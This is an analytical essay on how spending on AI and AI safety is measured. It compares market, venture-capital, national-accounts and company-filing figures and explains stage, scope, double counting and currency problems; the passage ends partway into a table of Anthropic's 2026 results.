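# Measuring how much governments and firms spend on AI and on AI safety

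## What a spending figure measures and why published figures disagree

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) pay for chips, buildings, electricity and researchers. Governments fund AI research and buy AI systems for their offices and armed forces. Some of this money goes to AI safety, meaning work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Market researchers, statisticians and journalists publish totals for AI spending, and a smaller group tries to estimate the safety part. The published totals can differ by a factor of a hundred, usually because the people who compiled them counted different things.

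The market research firm Gartner puts worldwide AI spending in 2026 at $2.75 trillion. Its November table appears in a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026 and gets $720–740 billion. Venture capital investors put $258.7 billion into AI firms in 2025, according to *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles economic statistics.

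Gartner's total covers what buyers worldwide pay across many markets. Infrastructure accounts for $1.56 trillion of it, and Gartner (2026) counts devices as infrastructure, along with servers, chips and networks. Services such as consulting and integration add $576 billion, and software adds $458 billion. Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots, account for $28 billion, so the table's figure for all AI spending is almost a hundred times its figure for spending on these models.

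Fitzgerald's total covers everything the four companies build and buy, whether or not it is for AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business. Press reports often don't separate AI spending from the total. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gives $745 billion as the expected AI infrastructure spending for 2026, which is the same as the top of the four firms' July guidance for all capital spending.

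The OECD's figure measures money that AI firms raised, which they may take years to spend. Financial News (2026) reports that the data firm PitchBook counted $267.9 billion for the same year, within 4% of the OECD's figure. AI's share of all venture capital differs more, at 52% in PitchBook's data and 61% in the OECD's, because PitchBook's total for all venture capital is $511.3 billion and the OECD's is $427.1 billion.

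### Five questions

The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* attributes the confusion to reports that mix actual expenditure with soft commitments, budget allocations and multi-year political plans, and that differ in scope, with some covering only research and development (R&D) and others including military AI. Anyone publishing or judging a figure can resolve this confusion by asking who spends, on what, in which period, at which stage, and in what unit. Fitzgerald's figure, in dollars, covers all capital spending by four American companies in calendar year 2026. The companies had spent about $515 billion of it by the end of September and planned to spend the rest.

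It can be unclear whose spending a data centre represents, because the company that uses it may not own it. Meta has agreed to contribute 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald could not tell whether Meta's 20% would appear in its reported capital spending. The other 80% will appear in somebody else's accounts, although the projects are being built to meet Meta's demand.

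The choice of what to include can change a total greatly. The OECD and the European Commission estimated that the European Union invested €257 billion in AI in 2023. They applied estimated AI shares to broad economic totals. According to the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed*, 41% of the €257 billion was skills (such as the pay of computing specialists and university teachers), 37% data and equipment, 13% R&D and 9% other intellectual property. Counting only R&D would give about €33 billion. The EU's target, from a plan it launched in 2018 and revised in 2021, was €20 billion a year by 2030. The OECD judges that target "largely met", though the 2023 estimate is nearly thirteen times as large. The people who set the target probably had a much narrower idea of AI investment than the people who measured it.

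Published figures also cover different periods. A "year" may be a calendar year, a company's financial year or the US government's fiscal year, which starts in October, and a headline figure for a national plan may cover five or ten years. Forecasts for a single year also change. In January, Gartner (2026) forecast $2.52 trillion for 2026. It had raised this to $2.60 trillion by May, and its November table has $2.75 trillion. The November table also has a line that the May table lacked, $30 billion for AI agents and assistants, so some of the movement between categories may be relabelling.

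A spending figure depends on the stage at which the money is counted. Money is announced, committed, appropriated (if a legislature is involved), put under contract, paid, and recorded as an expense. Newspapers use the word "spending" for all of these stages.

Figures also differ in their unit. Most are in money, but compute and headcount are also common. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, measured in chip-hours or in the money they pay for it. Training means adjusting a model on large amounts of data until it performs well. Inference means running the trained model, either for customers or for the company's own use. The same chips can often do both, so a chip order does not show how much of the capacity will go to developing new models and how much to serving customers. Headcount is the number of researchers working on a problem. It is sometimes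 the only thing an outsider can establish, but it leaves out the compute each researcher uses, which may cost more than the salary.

Spending can also change without a matching change in compute. Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise from $527.6 billion in 2026 to $957.2 billion in 2027, and attributes this partly to new construction and partly to "memflation", its word for memory-driven price rises. These price rises increase spending without adding compute.

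### One data centre in four sets of figures

Companies account for costs in two main ways. Salaries, electricity and rented computing are expenses, which a company records in the period it incurs them. A building or a server lasts for years, so the company records its purchase as capital expenditure (often "capex") and spreads the cost over the asset's useful life. The part it charges each year is called depreciation.

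Suppose a company announces a $10 billion data centre in 2026, signs the contracts in 2027, pays over three years and opens the site at the start of 2030. The servers cost $6.5 billion and last six years, and the building costs $3.5 billion and lasts 35. This is a realistic split, based on figures from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that Fitzgerald quotes. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure investment went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and 35% went on data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. Depreciation begins only when the site opens, because a company starts to depreciate an asset when it is ready for its intended use, as Alphabet (2026) explains in its quarterly filing. The charge is 6.5/6 + 3.5/35, or about $1.18 billion, in each of the first six years. After that, only the building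 is left to depreciate, at $0.1 billion a year.

| Year ($ billion) | Announced | Contracted | Paid (capital expenditure) | Charged as depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2027 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 2028 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2029 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2030–2035, each year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.18 |
| 2036–2064, each year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

How much did the company spend on this data centre in 2027? Ten billion dollars, two billion or nothing, depending on the column. In 2030 it pays the builders nothing and its accounts still carry a cost of $1.18 billion. Every column adds up to 10, so an analyst who stays in one column counts the whole project exactly once. An analyst who takes capital expenditure while the site is going up and depreciation once it is running will end up with 20. (The table leaves out electricity, staff and the new servers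 the company will presumably want in 2036.)

For a fast-growing company, the columns differ widely. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet spent $80.6 billion on capital expenditure and recorded $13.6 billion of depreciation. It also had $29.1 billion of property and equipment on its books that it had not yet paid for. In the third quarter, its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion and its depreciation was $8.4 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

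Commitments are larger again. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's filing that, at the end of September, the company had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that had not started. It had also promised to cover $98.5 billion of other firms' bills for data centres and power equipment if those firms fail to pay. A journalist writing about Alphabet's spending could put either $8.4 billion or $924.4 billion in a headline, and both figures would be genuine. But the larger one is a poor measure of a year's AI spending because it is a balance on a particular date, stretches over many years, and includes video licences and energy contracts.

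### From budget request to outlay

Public money goes through a similar sequence under different names. In the United States, the President submits a budget request, Congress acts on it and federal agencies carry out the resulting laws (White House, 2026). Congress grants budget authority, which CBO, the Congressional Budget Office, describes as the amount of money available to an agency for a specific purpose. The agency takes on an obligation when it signs a contract or awards a grant under that authority. The last step is the outlay, which the *Budget Glossary* (2005) from GAO, Congress's audit agency, defines as the issuing of cheques, cash or electronic transfers to settle an obligation.

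When Congress makes appropriations, it votes on budget authority rather than directly on outlays, according to the budget process chapter of the 2017 budget, available on govinfo, the government's publishing site. The distinction matters because authority can last beyond the year in which Congress grants it. GAO (2005) distinguishes one-year, multiple-year and no-year authority, and an agency with multiple-year or no-year authority may sign contracts well after the vote and pay even later.

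An agency might request $700 million for AI research in one fiscal year, receive $500 million from Congress, put $300 million under contract before the year ends (its obligations), and pay out $100 million (its outlays). All four figures are correct for that year. The request usually gets the most press because it comes out first, while "actual spending", as the National Priorities Project's *Federal Budget Glossary* uses the term, becomes available only after the fiscal year ends. The agency's outlays are comparable to a company's cash payments, and its obligations to a company's signed contracts. None of the four figures corresponds to depreciation.

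### Two meanings of "dual use"

Some spending is hard to classify even when its amount, year and stage are clear. People call this spending "dual use", but they use the term in two different senses.

In defence and export policy, "dual use" means that one technology or purchase serves both civilian and military ends. A government may rent cloud computing that its tax office and its army share, or fund research on image recognition that helps doctors read scans and helps drones find targets. Civil-military dual use does not change a country's total AI spending, but it affects how much of that total an analyst counts as military, and secrecy makes the military share harder to check.

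In AI safety, the phrase often refers to work that makes a model more able and also reduces risk, for which "dual-purpose work" is a clearer name. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably gives customers a better product and makes the model less likely to do something its user never wanted. An AI company could defend counting all of the cost as safety spending, or none of it. The total again stays the same, but the amount counted as safety can change a great deal, and so can any widely quoted ratio of safety spending to AI spending.

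If a defence ministry pays to make an autonomous vehicle's software more dependable, an analyst has to decide whether the money is military spending and whether it is safety spending, and neither answer determines the other.

### Who uses the numbers, and how exact they must be

Legislators want to know whether public spending matches what they voted for and whether a national strategy has led to real investment. Regulators need spending figures to set or enforce any rule that depends on what a company spends. Funders of safety research use them to look for neglected work, and forecasters use them to estimate how quickly developers can train larger models.

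These people can tolerate very different errors. A forecaster who cares about growth can use a series that is wrong by half, provided it is wrong by the same proportion every year. A funder may only need to know whether a field receives $10 million or $100 million. The OECD's estimate for the EU runs from €220 billion to €294 billion, about 14% either side of the central figure. That range is narrow enough to determine whether investment on the OECD's definition passed €20 billion, but far too wide for a legislator who wants to know whether it grew by 5% last year.

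A regulator enforcing a spending threshold has the least room for error in classifying spending. Suppose a law required AI developers to spend at least 10% of their research budget on safety, and a company reported 11%. If the regulator reclassified a tenth of the company's safety spending as ordinary product work, the share would fall to 9.9% and the company would be in breach.

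## Deciding what counts as AI spending and counting it once

Anyone adding up AI spending first has to decide what counts as AI. Some compilers count only the cost of developing a few highly capable models, while others include the price of every phone with an AI feature. Broader definitions usually include more money that buyers would have spent even without AI.

### From frontier models to phones

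The narrowest common scope is frontier model development. It covers what a handful of companies spend on staff, data and research compute (compute for experiments and training, not serving customers) to build the most capable models. Forecasters of AI capabilities want this figure, and it is probably the fairest one to compare with spending on safety research. It excludes spending by universities, smaller developers and customers who use the models. Few companies publish it, and market totals are a poor substitute. Gartner's total of $15.5 billion for AI models in 2025 measures what customers paid, and a developer's costs can be far above or below its sales.

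A count of all AI research spending includes universities, public laboratories and the research departments of ordinary companies. Legislators often want this total when they compare countries. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI R&D spending in 2023 was about €90 billion in the United States and €33 billion in the European Union. Research totals grow when companies classify routine software work as research. They can also miss much of the cost of compute, because a company that buys its own servers records them as equipment.

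AI infrastructure, meaning chips, servers, networks and data centres, is the useful scope for questions about electricity, chip supply or the growth of compute. Companies report much of this spending, so it is easier to count than research. But a data centre can run ordinary websites alongside AI, and infrastructure spending excludes the cost of employing the people who develop the models. Some compilers also define infrastructure more broadly. Gartner includes devices, which helps explain why its May forecast of $1.43 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2026 was $322 billion higher than what Gartner (2026) forecast in July for all data centre systems and rented cloud infrastructure together.

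Economists who study productivity care more about adoption, which is what a bank or a hospital spends on AI software, consultants, training and reorganising its work. Much of this spending happens inside firms. The salary of an employee who spends three months fitting a chatbot to the company's records is rarely counted as AI spending, while a consultancy's data projects are counted once it relabels them as AI. Estimates of adoption spending can also change quickly. In September 2025, Gartner (2025) estimated spending on AI services at $282.6 billion for that year, and four months later it put the same year's figure at $439.4 billion. This increase accounts for more than half of the rise in Gartner's total for 2025, from $1.48 trillion to $1.76 trillion. Gartner also rearranged its categories between the two estimates, so part of the rise may come from a wider definition.

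The widest scope includes products that merely contain AI. Gartner's September 2025 table lists $298.2 billion for smartphones with generative AI and $90.4 billion for AI PCs in 2025. Together they make up 26% of the $1.48 trillion total, and the smartphone figure alone is 21 times the figure for generative AI models. They also equal almost half of Gartner's $790 billion figure for all devices that year, so Gartner is probably counting the full price of each device. Such a figure can help a chip designer size the market for phone processors, but it overstates spending on AI because it includes screens, batteries and cameras. If AI features accounted for a tenth of each device's price, counting only that share would reduce the two categories from $389 billion to $39 billion, and the total to $1.13 trillion.

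### A market total beside a venture capital total

Gartner (2026) bases its IT spending forecasts mainly on an analysis of sales by more than a thousand vendors, whereas the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* counts money that private AI firms raised from investors. Both sources have figures for 2025, so comparing them for that year avoids any difference in period.

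| Item, 2025 | Gartner's AI spending | OECD's AI venture capital |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $1,764.9 billion | $258.7 billion |
| Infrastructure | $975.6 billion paid for servers, chips, networks, devices and rented capacity | $109.3 billion raised by IT infrastructure and hosting firms |
| Generative AI | $15.5 billion paid for AI models | $35.3 billion raised by generative AI firms |
| Services | $436.4 billion | Only what venture-backed service firms raised |
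| Software | $282.9 billion | Only what venture-backed software firms raised |
| Phones and PCs with AI features | Included | Left out |
| Servers that a listed company buys from its own profits | Included | Left out |
| Salaries at an AI developer | Left out, except as part of the price of what it sells | Included if investors' money pays for them |

Gartner's total is almost seven times the OECD's. Most of the difference is spending by big technology companies, which buy equipment with their own money, and by customers, who buy products rather than shares. In generative AI, however, investors put more than twice as much into firms as customers paid for models, which is common in an industry building ahead of demand.

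The rows are less alike than their labels suggest, because the OECD classifies whole firms. According to its methodological note, *Preqin data*, the OECD finds AI firms through the industry labels of the data company Preqin and through keywords in each firm's description, such as "machine learning", "predictive analytics" and "autonomous vehicles". If a drug company with "machine learning" in its description raises $200 million, the whole amount counts as AI investment, even if most of it pays for clinical trials. The OECD can also leave a firm out of a category where most people would put it. It reports that the five largest AI deals of 2025 came to nearly $63 billion, more than its total for generative AI, so at least one of the five must have gone to a firm that it did not label as generative.

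The OECD leaves out mergers and sales of existing shares because that money goes to other investors rather than to the firm. This rule is sensible for measuring how much AI firms have available to spend. But totals differ between databases, which cover different firms and label them differently. PitchBook's figure for 2025 is close to the OECD's, while *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025* (Çelebi, 2026) reports a total from the data firm Crunchbase that is 18% lower. Totals within a single database can also change over time. Preqin, for example, often adds smaller deals long after they close.

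Venture capital figures show where investors expect growth. Adding them to Gartner's market total would count much of the money twice, because AI firms spend it on chips, software and cloud capacity that the total already includes.

### The OECD and European Commission method

Statisticians could in principle ask every firm and ministry what it spends on AI. Hardly any of them keep accounts that way, so the OECD and the European Commission worked downwards from totals that national statisticians already publish. They took what a country spends on, say, software, and multiplied it by an estimate of AI's share. The OECD calls this multiplier an AI intensity coefficient; "AI share coefficient" is a plainer name. For each country,

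AI investment = (spending on item 1 × AI share of item 1) + (spending on item 2 × AI share of item 2) + …

Fonteneau and colleagues apply this to ten items in four asset groups. In the table, ICT stands for information and communication technology.

| Asset group | Item | AI share coefficient | EU result, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Pay of ICT specialists | University places with AI content ÷ ICT specialists with degrees | €101.3 billion |
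| Skills | Pay of university teachers | AI degree programmes ÷ all degree programmes | €0.3 billion |
| Skills | Corporate training | AI patents ÷ all patents | €3.7 billion |
| R&D | R&D | Average of AI's share of patents and its share of research publications | €33.4 billion |
| Data and equipment | Computer hardware, software and databases, telecommunications equipment | AI patents ÷ ICT patents | €95.4 billion |
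| Other intellectual property | Organisational capital, brands, product design | AI patents ÷ all patents | €22.9 billion |

These come to the €257 billion that the OECD compared with the EU's €20 billion target. About 73% of it is private.

Using patents to estimate spending requires two assumptions. The first is that the mix of products firms buy resembles the mix on sale, so that if a fifth of software products use AI, about a fifth of software spending goes on AI. The second is that the mix of patents also resembles the mix of products on sale. Either assumption could be wrong. A software company may sell an AI product for years without patenting anything, and a patent may never lead to a product. The method is attractive because it covers public and private money in all 27 countries, relies mostly on official data and lets anyone who disagrees with a coefficient replace it.

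The biggest item has the oddest coefficient, which determines 39% of the EU total. No country-level count of AI specialists was available, so Fonteneau and colleagues divided the number of places on university programmes with AI content in 2020–21 by the number of ICT specialists with degrees. This compares student places with a workforce built up over decades. As a result, 57% of Romania's ICT specialists count as AI specialists, compared with 9% of France's and none of Slovenia's.

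Patents affect another 60%, and the patent coefficients for small countries are odd. Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents in the data, so the method attributes no AI investment to them in hardware, software or telecommunications equipment. Lithuania's coefficient for the same items is 1.333, so the method attributes €2.8 billion to AI in 2023, although the country spent only about €2.1 billion on these items. A share above 100% is possible because Fonteneau and colleagues identified AI patents and ICT patents by separate rules, so a patent can count as AI without counting as ICT. Several other small countries have coefficients that look like simple fractions (0.5 for Croatia and Hungary, 0.25 for Latvia), which suggests that the coefficients depend on a handful of patents. If Lithuania's came from four AI patents and three ICT patents, one more ICT patent would have cut its estimated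 AI investment by €0.7 billion.

### What an error in the coefficient does

Suppose a country spends €10 billion a year on software and databases, and has 200 ICT patents and 40 AI patents. The coefficient is 40/200, or 0.20, so estimated AI software investment is €10 billion × 0.20 = €2 billion. If AI's true share of software spending is 0.15, actual investment is €1.5 billion and the estimate is a third too high. Even if the €10 billion is exact, the estimate is wrong by the same percentage as the coefficient.

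An error of a given size changes the result proportionally more when the coefficient is small. If organisational capital (roughly, a firm's knowledge of how to run itself) is €100 billion and the coefficient is 0.03, an error of one percentage point moves the result from €3 billion to €2 billion or €4 billion, a third either way. The same error on a coefficient of 0.20 moves the result by a twentieth. Errors also don't reliably cancel across categories, because several of them use the same patent data. If AI firms patent less than other firms, the estimates for every category that relies on patents will be too low.

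Fonteneau and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the patent coefficients with averages of patents and other measures. The estimate for the EU fell by only 6%, to €242 billion, but the estimates for individual countries changed much more. Romania's AI investment estimate rose by 77%, while Lithuania's fell by 36% and France's by 17%. However, the test left the coefficient for ICT specialists' pay unchanged.

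The published range of €220 billion to €294 billion is too narrow to serve as a margin of error, because it reflects only modest changes in the coefficients. Fonteneau and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by one plus or minus its standard deviation across countries. For AI's share of all patents, the average is 0.031 and the standard deviation is about 0.024, so this procedure changes the coefficient by only about 2.4%. Adding or subtracting the standard deviation, which is the more usual way to express such a spread, would change it by more than 75%. For data and equipment, the standard deviation is about as large as the average, so the same method would give a range from roughly zero to double. That range would probably be too wide for the EU as a whole, because the spread partly reflects real differences between countries and the largest countries have more patents to count.

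Comparisons over time have a similar problem. In the EU series, spending on data and equipment rises from about €20 billion in 2015 to just under €100 billion, then dips in 2023. Fonteneau and colleagues attribute the dip largely to a fall in AI's share of patents. A legislator who sees only the total might conclude that firms had cut back on AI equipment.

An earlier EU estimate shows how much these choices matter. AI Watch, a European Commission research project, also started from national accounts but put AI investment at between €12.7 billion and €16 billion in 2020, compared with the newer estimate of €257 billion for 2023. Growth can't explain the difference, because the newer method gives more than €16 billion for data and equipment alone in 2015.

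Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that they also left out energy, filled gaps in the data on German public spending on hardware with ratios from Austria and Sweden, and could not properly capture AI services that firms import. They describe their results as broad estimates. Their method is the best published for estimating the order of magnitude of AI spending in the EU, but it would be unwise to use it to judge whether one member state has overtaken another.

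### AI in the national accounts

Better figures may eventually come from the national accounts, the system of statistics behind gross domestic product (GDP). Countries compile these accounts according to an international manual, the System of National Accounts (SNA). Its new edition, which the UN (2025) has recommended as the international standard, is the first to mention AI as a kind of asset.

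The new edition treats AI as software, not as a separate asset. The UN's *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the manual, describes AI as a special type of software within a class called "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems". The manual encourages countries to report AI as an "of which" item inside that class, but a country can follow the manual and still publish only the combined number.

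Even a country that reports the item will publish a figure much narrower than "AI spending", because the manual puts the other costs elsewhere. Chips and servers are ICT equipment. Data has its own class, and the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* recommends excluding the cost of training data from the value of AI so that statisticians don't count the data as an asset twice. The draft chapter allows an exception for data that a developer assembled for one AI program and cannot use again. Most cloud computing is intermediate consumption, an input that a business uses up in producing something else, rather than investment by the customer. But a dedicated server counts as the customer's own asset if the customer has a long-term contract for it and bears the operating risk.

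The national accounts and Gartner treat products that contain AI in opposite ways. In the working group's example, a farmer buys an autonomous tractor, and the national accounts count the whole price as machinery. Gartner appears to count the whole price of an AI phone as AI. Both rules are easy to apply, but neither measures what the AI in the product is worth.

An AI system that a company develops for its own use will enter the accounts at its production cost, usually with a mark-up. Fonteneau and colleagues expect this to give conservative figures, since a successful model may be worth far more than it cost. According to the OECD's *Investment*, data on the new basis is unlikely to cover enough countries for comparison before about 2030, and until then compilers will have to rely on coefficients or company accounts.

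### One dollar in four totals

Even when the scope is clear, the total can be too large, because companies in the AI industry buy from one another and the same money can be counted more than once. For example, an investor might put one dollar into an AI lab, which spends it on renting compute from a cloud provider. The cloud provider then uses it to buy chips, and the chipmaker records a sale.

| Who handles the dollar | Where it appears | What people call it |
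|---|---|---|
| Investor | Venture capital database | AI investment |
| Lab | The lab's accounts | Compute costs |
| Cloud provider | The cloud provider's accounts | Capital expenditure |
| Chipmaker | The chipmaker's accounts | Revenue from AI |

Adding these entries up gives four dollars, but the industry has received only one dollar from outside. Each entry is correct, and a journalist could reasonably quote any of them.

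Real companies keep some of the money at each step. Suppose an investor gives a lab $100 million, and the lab pays all of it to a cloud provider. The cloud provider spends $60 million on chips and $10 million on electricity. The chipmaker pays its suppliers $20 million for manufacturing and memory. Adding the investment and all the sales gives 100 + 100 + 60 + 10 + 20 = $290 million.

One remedy is to count only what final purchasers spend. The lab is the last buyer in this chain, so the total is the $100 million it paid for compute. The other is to count only value added, which is each firm's sales minus what it bought from other firms. The suppliers add $20 million (assuming they buy nothing), the chipmaker $40 million (60 − 20), the power company $10 million and the cloud provider $30 million (100 − 60 − 10), which also sums to $100 million.

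Counting final purchasers is simpler and usually needs only one set of accounts, but the analyst has to decide who the final purchaser is. It is the lab if the question is how much the lab spends on research. If the question is how much companies are investing in data centres, it is the cloud provider, and the analyst leaves out the lab's rent. Counting value added needs much more data, but it shows which firms and countries earn the money.

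The example also assumed that the chips wear out within the year. Servers generally last about six years, so a cloud provider may pay for one in 2026 and recover the cost from customers until 2032. Adding up server purchases and cloud rentals over those years counts the server twice, first in the purchase and then gradually in the rent. This double count is easy to miss because the purchase and the rent fall in different periods.

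Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter it announced in November 2026, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nearly all of that data-centre revenue, about $108 billion, is spending by other organisations. Some of it is part of the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026, so adding Nvidia's sales to that total would count many of the same chips twice. Counting only the value each firm adds would still attribute much of the money to Nvidia, because value added includes profit, wages and taxes, and Nvidia's net income alone was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. Any gains on shares that Nvidia owns would have to be subtracted from that income.

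Anthropic, an AI developer, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, or $15 billion over a full year. This is a cost to Anthropic and revenue to SpaceX, so an analyst who added the two would report $30 billion for $15 billion of compute. Spending on the chips that provide this compute also appears in SpaceX's capital expenditure and in some chipmaker's revenue, probably for an earlier year.

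A seller can also finance its own sales. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on that company's chips, the venture capital total and the chipmaker's revenue each rise by $10 billion, although no outside money has come in. Counting only what final purchasers spend still gives the correct cost of the chips, but it doesn't show that the seller financed the purchase, which matters if the sale is treated as evidence of demand.

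Published totals may also count some spending twice. Gartner's September 2025 forecast of AI spending in 2026 includes both $329.5 billion for AI servers and $267.9 billion for AI chips in its $2.02 trillion total. Its forecast for all IT spending has no line for chips, presumably because buyers get them inside a server, PC or phone. If all the chips in the AI forecast went into machines that Gartner also counted, the AI total would be $268 billion too high, or about 13% of the total. Gartner does not explain in the release whether it removed the overlap, so dividing its AI total by its IT total is risky. The May and July forecasts for 2026 give $2.59 trillion for AI and $6.37 trillion for all IT, a ratio of 41%, but the AI figure may include chips twice and the IT figure probably doesn't.

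The EU estimate can also count some spending twice. Statisticians often value software that a firm writes for itself as a percentage of what it pays its ICT specialists. Fonteneau and colleagues count AI's share of software investment and also AI's share of all ICT specialists' pay, so the salary of a programmer who builds an AI system in-house can enter the total under both headings. They defend counting all of the pay as investment by arguing that AI is an immature technology, which supports using a broad definition but doesn't remove the overlap.

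### Why commitments don't belong in an annual total

Long contracts cause another kind of double counting. Suppose a lab signs a five-year, $50 billion contract for compute on 1 January and pays $10 billion a year. An analyst who counts both the commitment and the payments will record $60 billion in the first year and $100 billion over the five years, twice the actual spending.

Year-end balances are even more misleading. The lab still owes $40 billion after the first year, then $30 billion, $20 billion, $10 billion and nothing. These balances also add up to $100 billion, but the sum is meaningless because it counts most of the debt more than once. The cloud provider will probably report the same contract as future revenue, so an analyst who adds up commitments from both sides doubles the figure again.

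Dividing a contract's total value by its length in years gives a good estimate of annual spending only if the payments are even. Payments under compute contracts often start small while the provider builds the data centre, so a fifth of a five-year contract's value can be far too high for the first year and too low for the last. A published payment schedule is much better evidence. Where there isn't one, an analyst can report commitments in a separate column with their end dates and leave them out of the annual total.

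### Exchange rates and purchasing power

Comparing countries requires a common currency, and even specialists can make mistakes in converting. The OECD wrote that AI investment in the EU could have been as much as €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times the world's AI venture capital that year. That venture capital totaled $123.6 billion, and 294 ÷ 123.6 is 2.4, so the OECD apparently didn't convert the euros into dollars. At 2023's average rate of about $1.08 to the euro, €294 billion was $318 billion and the ratio was 2.6.

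Exchange rates also move for reasons unrelated to AI. The central EU estimate of €257 billion is $278 billion at $1.08 per euro and $308 billion at $1.20. If the euro strengthened by that much between two years, a table in dollars would show European AI investment growing by 11% even if spending in euros had not changed. A country's own currency is better for measuring growth within that country.

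Market exchange rates also ignore differences in prices. A researcher's salary in a poorer country may convert to far fewer dollars than an American one but pay for the same work. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates correct for this by converting currencies according to what the same basket of goods and services costs in each country. The OECD uses PPP to weight countries when it averages their investment rates. Fonteneau and colleagues used market exchange rates to compare the EU with other economies, and found that the United States spent 2.7 times as much on AI R&D as the EU. If a euro of R&D spending bought a third more research in the EU than the same money in the United States, the ratio adjusted for prices would be about 2.0.

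Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates suit salaries better than chips, because chips trade on a world market at roughly the same dollar price everywhere. If a country spends 800 million units of its currency on AI, and the dollar is worth 8 units at the market rate and 4 at the PPP rate, the spending comes to $100 million at the market rate and $200 million at the PPP rate. If 60% of the money goes to imported chips and 40% to local staff, the most sensible figure is $140 million, made up of $60 million for chips at the market rate and $80 million for staff at the PPP rate. Few published comparisons make this split, and the case for it gets stronger as compute takes up more of the budget.

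Currency conversion cannot correct a figure that is already distorted in its own currency. Fonteneau and colleagues give Ireland €4.3 billion of AI R&D in 2023, more than France's €3.9 billion. The Irish total comes from national accounts, where R&D investment rises and falls as multinational companies move patents and other intellectual property in and out of the country. The OECD reports that Ireland's R&D investment fell from 11.4% of GDP in 2023 to 5.1% in 2024, while spending on research carried out in Ireland fell only from 1.5% to 1.4%. If Ireland's AI R&D for 2023 were scaled down by the ratio of that year's two percentages, it would be a little under €0.6 billion.

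## Reading AI spending from company accounts

A company's own accounts are usually the best evidence of its AI spending. They are prepared to show investors what the business earns and owes, so they rarely include a line for AI, and an analyst has to estimate the figure from other lines. At a large technology group such as Alphabet or Amazon, the main difficulty is separating AI from the rest of a much bigger business. Nearly all spending at an AI lab such as Anthropic or OpenAI is on AI, so the difficulty there is separating compute costs from staff costs, and the cost of research from the cost of serving customers.

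### Large technology groups

A listed company reports its capital expenditure as one sum. Accounting rules require it to list what it owns by type (land, buildings, equipment) but not by use. Reporting by use would be hard, because the same server can train a model in March and rank advertisements in June. Companies also have a commercial reason not to publish a breakdown by use, since it would show competitors how much they spend on new models. Alphabet's 65 to 35 split between servers and buildings helps analysts estimate depreciation, but it does not show how much of the spending is for AI.

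Segment reporting gives a little more detail. American rules require a company to report separately on the parts of its business, usually product lines or regions, that its top executive reviews when deciding where to put money. Amazon's cloud business accounted for about 65% of the company's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, which could serve as a first estimate of AI's share. But the cloud business also buys servers for ordinary websites and databases, and the rest of Amazon buys some AI equipment for its warehouses. The cost of developing models may not be in any product segment. Alphabet, for example, has reported shared AI research, including the development of its general models, in a group-wide line with corporate overheads.

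An analyst can estimate the AI part of capital expenditure by subtracting ordinary spending or by counting hardware. Suppose a company spent $30 billion in 2022, before the boom in generative AI, and $180 billion in 2026. If its ordinary spending had grown by 10% a year, it would have reached $44 billion, leaving $136 billion (76%) for AI. At 20% a year, it would have reached $62 billion, leaving $118 billion (65%).

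To count hardware, the analyst uses chipmakers' sales, building permits and satellite images of data centres. Suppose the analyst estimates from these that the group installed 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, at $50,000 each including a share of the server and network. That is $75 billion. At Alphabet's ratio of 65 to 35, buildings add $40 billion, for a total of $115 billion (64%). At $60,000 a chip, the total is $138 billion (77%).

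The two methods can give different results because of older kinds of machine learning. A system for ranking advertisements was probably already running in 2022, so the subtraction method counts it as ordinary spending, while the chip-counting method counts its AI chips as AI spending. Neither result is wrong, but an analyst should choose one method before comparing companies.

Some companies include certain long data-centre leases in their headline capital expenditure, while others include only cash payments, so two companies with identical buildings can report different totals. Capital expenditure also excludes the pay of AI researchers, which companies report within R&D expense together with the pay of engineers who work on phones or maps. Outsiders usually have to estimate AI researchers' pay from headcount.

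### The accounts of two labs

Before October 2026, outsiders learned about leading labs' costs mostly from leaks and press reports. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, led to the first detailed public accounts of such a company. A company files a Form S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to register shares before selling them to the public. A week later Anthropic filed an amendment with results to the end of September. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that these interim results are unaudited.

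The first-half figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the later ones come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies. Total operating costs are revenue plus the operating loss.

| Anthropic, 2026 ($ billion) | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
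| Revenue | 16.286 | 16.956 | 33.242 |
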